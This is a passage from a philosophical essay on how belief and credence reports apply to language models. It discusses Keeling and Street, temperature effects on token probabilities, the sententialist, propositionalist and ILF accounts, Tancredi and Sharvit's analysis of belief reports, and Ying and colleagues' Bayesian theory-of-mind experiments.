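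On a deflationary reading, the report is only about which token is likely to come next. It might mean, for example, that the model gives "True" a probability of 0.75 after a prompt that asks whether Fincher directed the film. Keeling and Street object that researchers attribute credences in claims about films and much else, not only about token order. A less extreme reading is that the numbers are useful outputs that needn't reflect any credence. Keeling and Street reply that many of the researchers want honest models and distinguish a model that reports its own confidence from one that imitates a well-calibrated person.

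Keeling and Street's argument is good evidence of what the researchers they discuss mean, but other researchers may mean less when they attribute beliefs to a model. Smolin and Wilder, for example, judge belief attributions only by how well they predict behaviour. Keeling and Street also argue that researchers can't be using "credence" just to summarise a pattern of choices, because the evidence those researchers cite isn't mainly about choices. That was a reasonable point in 2024, but 13 of the 16 outputs in Smolin and Wilder's study are choices.

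The deflationary reading differs from the metalinguistic account. It attributes to the model a probability for the claim that one token follows others, whereas a sententialist attributes to the model a credence in the sentence "Fincher directed *Fight Club*", which is about a director and a film. A sententialist can agree with Keeling and Street that the report is literal and still disagree with a propositionalist about what the credence is in.

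Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have credences but consider the evidence inconclusive. Even if credences exist, they doubt that current methods measure them. One problem is a setting called temperature, which controls how evenly the network spreads probability over tokens. With just two possible tokens, "Yes" and "No", and a difference of 1 between their raw scores, the formula is:

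> probability of "Yes" = 1 / (1 + e^(−1/T))

Here T is the temperature, which the user can change without changing anything the model has learned. The probability is 73% at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5, and 62% at T = 2. Keeling and Street suggest that the value used in training, typically 1, is the least arbitrary choice. Smolin and Wilder used 1 throughout.

Another problem is how to turn token probabilities into a credence. A formula that counts only assent and dissent, like the one based on minimal assent, ignores replies such as "probably" and "unsure", which also express attitudes to the claim. If "Yes" has a probability of 70% and "probably" has 12%, there is no obvious way to combine them into one degree of belief.

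Rewording a question can also give one content two credences, and assigning credences to sentences doesn't always avoid this. A model can give different probabilities after "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?", although both questions concern the sentence "Fincher directed *Fight Club*". Sententialists and ILF theorists then have the same problem as propositionalists. All three do better to treat each output as a noisy measurement of the credence, as Smolin and Wilder do.

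### Sentences as a scale of measurement

Davidson and other philosophers have compared the sentences in belief reports with the numbers we use to measure temperature. When we say that a cup of tea is at 60 °C, we relate the tea to the number 60. The tea doesn't contain the number, and we could have given the same temperature as 140 °F. On this view, a that-clause also picks out a state of the believer by its place on a scale.

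The comparison explains how a report about a cat, a reader in Lyon or a library model can be true even though the believer has never encountered the reporter's sentence. It also gives us a reason not to assume that every feature of the sentence corresponds to something in the believer. Water at 60 °C is hotter than water at 30 °C, but it isn't twice as hot, although 60 is twice 30. Likewise, some relations between sentences, such as support and contradiction, may correspond to relations between beliefs, while the number of words in a sentence may correspond to nothing in the believer.

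Smolin and Wilder's z is a measurement of this kind. The yes-or-no decisions alone would not have fixed its scale. Smolin and Wilder could have shifted or stretched the log-odds of every z, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, and adjusted a and b to match, without changing the predicted decisions. They fixed the scale by assuming that the probability a model states equals z on average.

The comparison doesn't favour the metalinguistic account, even though a that-clause contains a sentence. We learn nothing about the tea from "60" unless we know the unit, and, as in Church's objection, we learn nothing about the model from a string of English words unless we know what the words mean. A sententialist can include the meaning in the scale, just as "60 °C" includes the unit. An ILF theorist can use trees as the points on the scale, and a propositionalist can use contents.

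The scales differ in how finely they divide beliefs. For example, replacing "Twain" with "Clemens" in a belief report changes the corresponding point on a scale of interpreted logical forms (ILFs), but not on a scale of possible-worlds contents. A finer scale is better only if its extra divisions match differences in the believer. They may not if the believer is a model that has connected the two names.

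The possible-worlds scale has the best-developed theory behind it. Keeling and Street cite a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage about agents who choose between acts whose outcomes depend on the state of the world. If an agent's preferences satisfy certain conditions, we can represent the agent as maximising expected utility with exactly one credence function. Savage assigns those credences to sets of states, not to sentences. No comparable theorem determines which English sentence a model's choices express.

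### Reporting what follows from a belief

The measurement analogy still treats the that-clause as picking out the model's own belief. Tancredi and Sharvit (2022), in *Belief or consequences*, argue that it need not. On their analysis, "X believes that S" is true relative to a judge, such as the speaker or the hearer, if:

- the judge can infer S by accepting one or more of X's beliefs for the sake of argument, with help from the judge's own beliefs if necessary; and
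- the judge's own beliefs would not be enough without X's.

One of their examples is Mary, who writes "2 + 2 = 1 + 4" and "1 + 4 = 7" on a test. We can report that Mary believes 2 + 2 = 7, because that follows from her two answers. We can also report that she believes 2 + 2 = 5, because that follows from "2 + 2 = 1 + 4" and our own knowledge that 1 + 4 = 5. We can make both reports even if she never wrote or thought "2 + 2 = 7" or "2 + 2 = 5".

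The possible-worlds account does badly here. In Jaakko Hintikka's version, a person believes whatever is true in every world compatible with all her beliefs. No world is compatible with Mary's arithmetical beliefs, so she would believe everything, including claims about imaginary numbers, a concept she lacks. Tancredi and Sharvit avoid this result by starting from particular beliefs and permitting only a limited kind of inference.

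Their analysis gives the librarian a way to justify her choice of words. Suppose the library model believes that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn* but takes Samuel Clemens to be someone else. She can reason as follows:

1. Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn*. (This is the model's belief.)
2. Whatever is true of Mark Twain is true of Samuel Clemens. (This is her own belief.)
3. So Samuel Clemens wrote *Huckleberry Finn*.

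"The model believes that Samuel Clemens wrote *Huckleberry Finn*" is therefore true if the name has the librarian's meaning, but false if it has the model's, because the model doesn't accept that what is true of Twain is true of Clemens. Similarly, an observer can say that the edited model that sends tourists to Rome believes that the tallest structure in Paris in 1900 is in Rome, even if that description plays no part in the model's travel advice.

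A report can now contain the reporter's mistakes as well as the model's. If the librarian thinks that "Mark Twain" was a pen name of Nathaniel Hawthorne, then relative to her it is true that the model believes Hawthorne wrote the novel. A hearer who knows that Twain wasn't Hawthorne will reject the report. Even if the report is true relative to both the librarian and the hearer, the hearer may make bad predictions from it because she can't tell which part came from the model. This is one reason the reporter should consider what the hearer wants to know when choosing words.

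The ILF theory gets the same two readings of the Clemens report by letting the name move out of the that-clause. But Tancredi and Sharvit also let predicates move. They describe Hal, who thinks that a number is prime if it is one less than a cube, and so says that 26 is prime, since 26 = 27 − 1. We can say that Hal believes 26 is prime, using the word as he does, but also that he doesn't believe it is prime in our sense. An ILF theorist could treat these as two words spelled "prime", like the two words spelled "bank". If a model called 26 prime, an observer could ask it for more examples. If it listed 7, 26 and 63, it would probably be using Hal's definition rather than making a mistake about factors.

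Sententialists can claim part of this analysis. In Tancredi and Sharvit's formal system, "believe" applies to an expression of English, which the system then translates according to the believer's understanding of the words. But Tancredi and Sharvit don't treat the underlying beliefs as sentences, and they need the translation because a quotation alone doesn't capture how the believer understands the words.

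### How people judge reports about an agent they watch

Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) studied how people evaluate belief reports without hearing from the believer. In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, they showed 100 people animations of a player moving through a maze to reach one of four gems, some of them behind locked doors. The player knew which boxes contained the keys, but the participants didn't. Each participant watched 9 of 18 scenarios and rated statements such as "The player believes that there is a red key in box 1" on a seven-point scale.

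In one scenario, the player picked up a red key, which only one gem required. The player also needed a blue key to reach that gem, but walked past box 1. Participants concluded that the player didn't believe there was a blue key in box 1. They worked out the goal and the belief together, as Lewis's interpreter does with Karl.

The researchers built a computer model of this reasoning in which the player acts roughly rationally. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the participants'. A simpler version, in which the player always moves closer to the gem regardless of the need for keys, had a correlation of only 0.04.

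The best match came from rating each statement by the evidence for it, not by its overall probability:

> rating = P(actions if the statement is true) / [P(actions if it is true) + P(actions if it is false)]

An invented case shows the difference. The only red key is equally likely at the start to be in any of three boxes. The player's moves have a probability of 0.9 if the key is in box 1 and 0.3 if it is in box 2 or box 3.

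| The player believes that the red key is in | Probability | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| box 1 | 60% | 75% |
| box 1 or box 2 | 80% | 67% |

The statement that the key is in box 1 or box 2 is more probable than the statement that it is in box 1, but it gets a lower rating. Yet a player who believes that the key is in box 1 presumably also believes that it is in box 1 or box 2, and that report would be true on Tancredi and Sharvit's analysis. Ying and colleagues suggest that people are willing to attribute a belief only if they have evidence for it. If so, people may give a low rating to a report that is probably true. This gives some support to the naive Russellian claim that "Ann believes that Samuel Clemens wrote *Huckleberry Finn*" only sounds false, although nothing in the maze had two names, so reports of this kind weren't tested.

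The same group later allowed the player to be uncertain or mistaken, and had some participants write statements for others to rate. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) counts the player as believing something if the player gives it a probability of at least 0.75, a threshold fitted to people's ratings. The threshold for believing that something "might" be so is 0.20. By these thresholds, a model with a degree of belief of 0.6 that a patient has kidney disease believes that he might have it, but not that he does.

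Both computer models represent the player's beliefs using possible states of the maze, so two statements that are true in the same states always get the same probability. This is a small-scale version of the possible-worlds account, and it worked well when people judged beliefs about keys and boxes. A sententialist or an ILF theorist can accept the result, because Quine's relation to a sentence and Higginbotham's similarity between trees both allow for a player who never speaks. Challenging any of these accounts would require a player who comes to the same box from two directions and mistakes it for two boxes. Participants would then have to decide whether "box 1" and "the box by the blue door" are interchangeable in a report of what the player believes.
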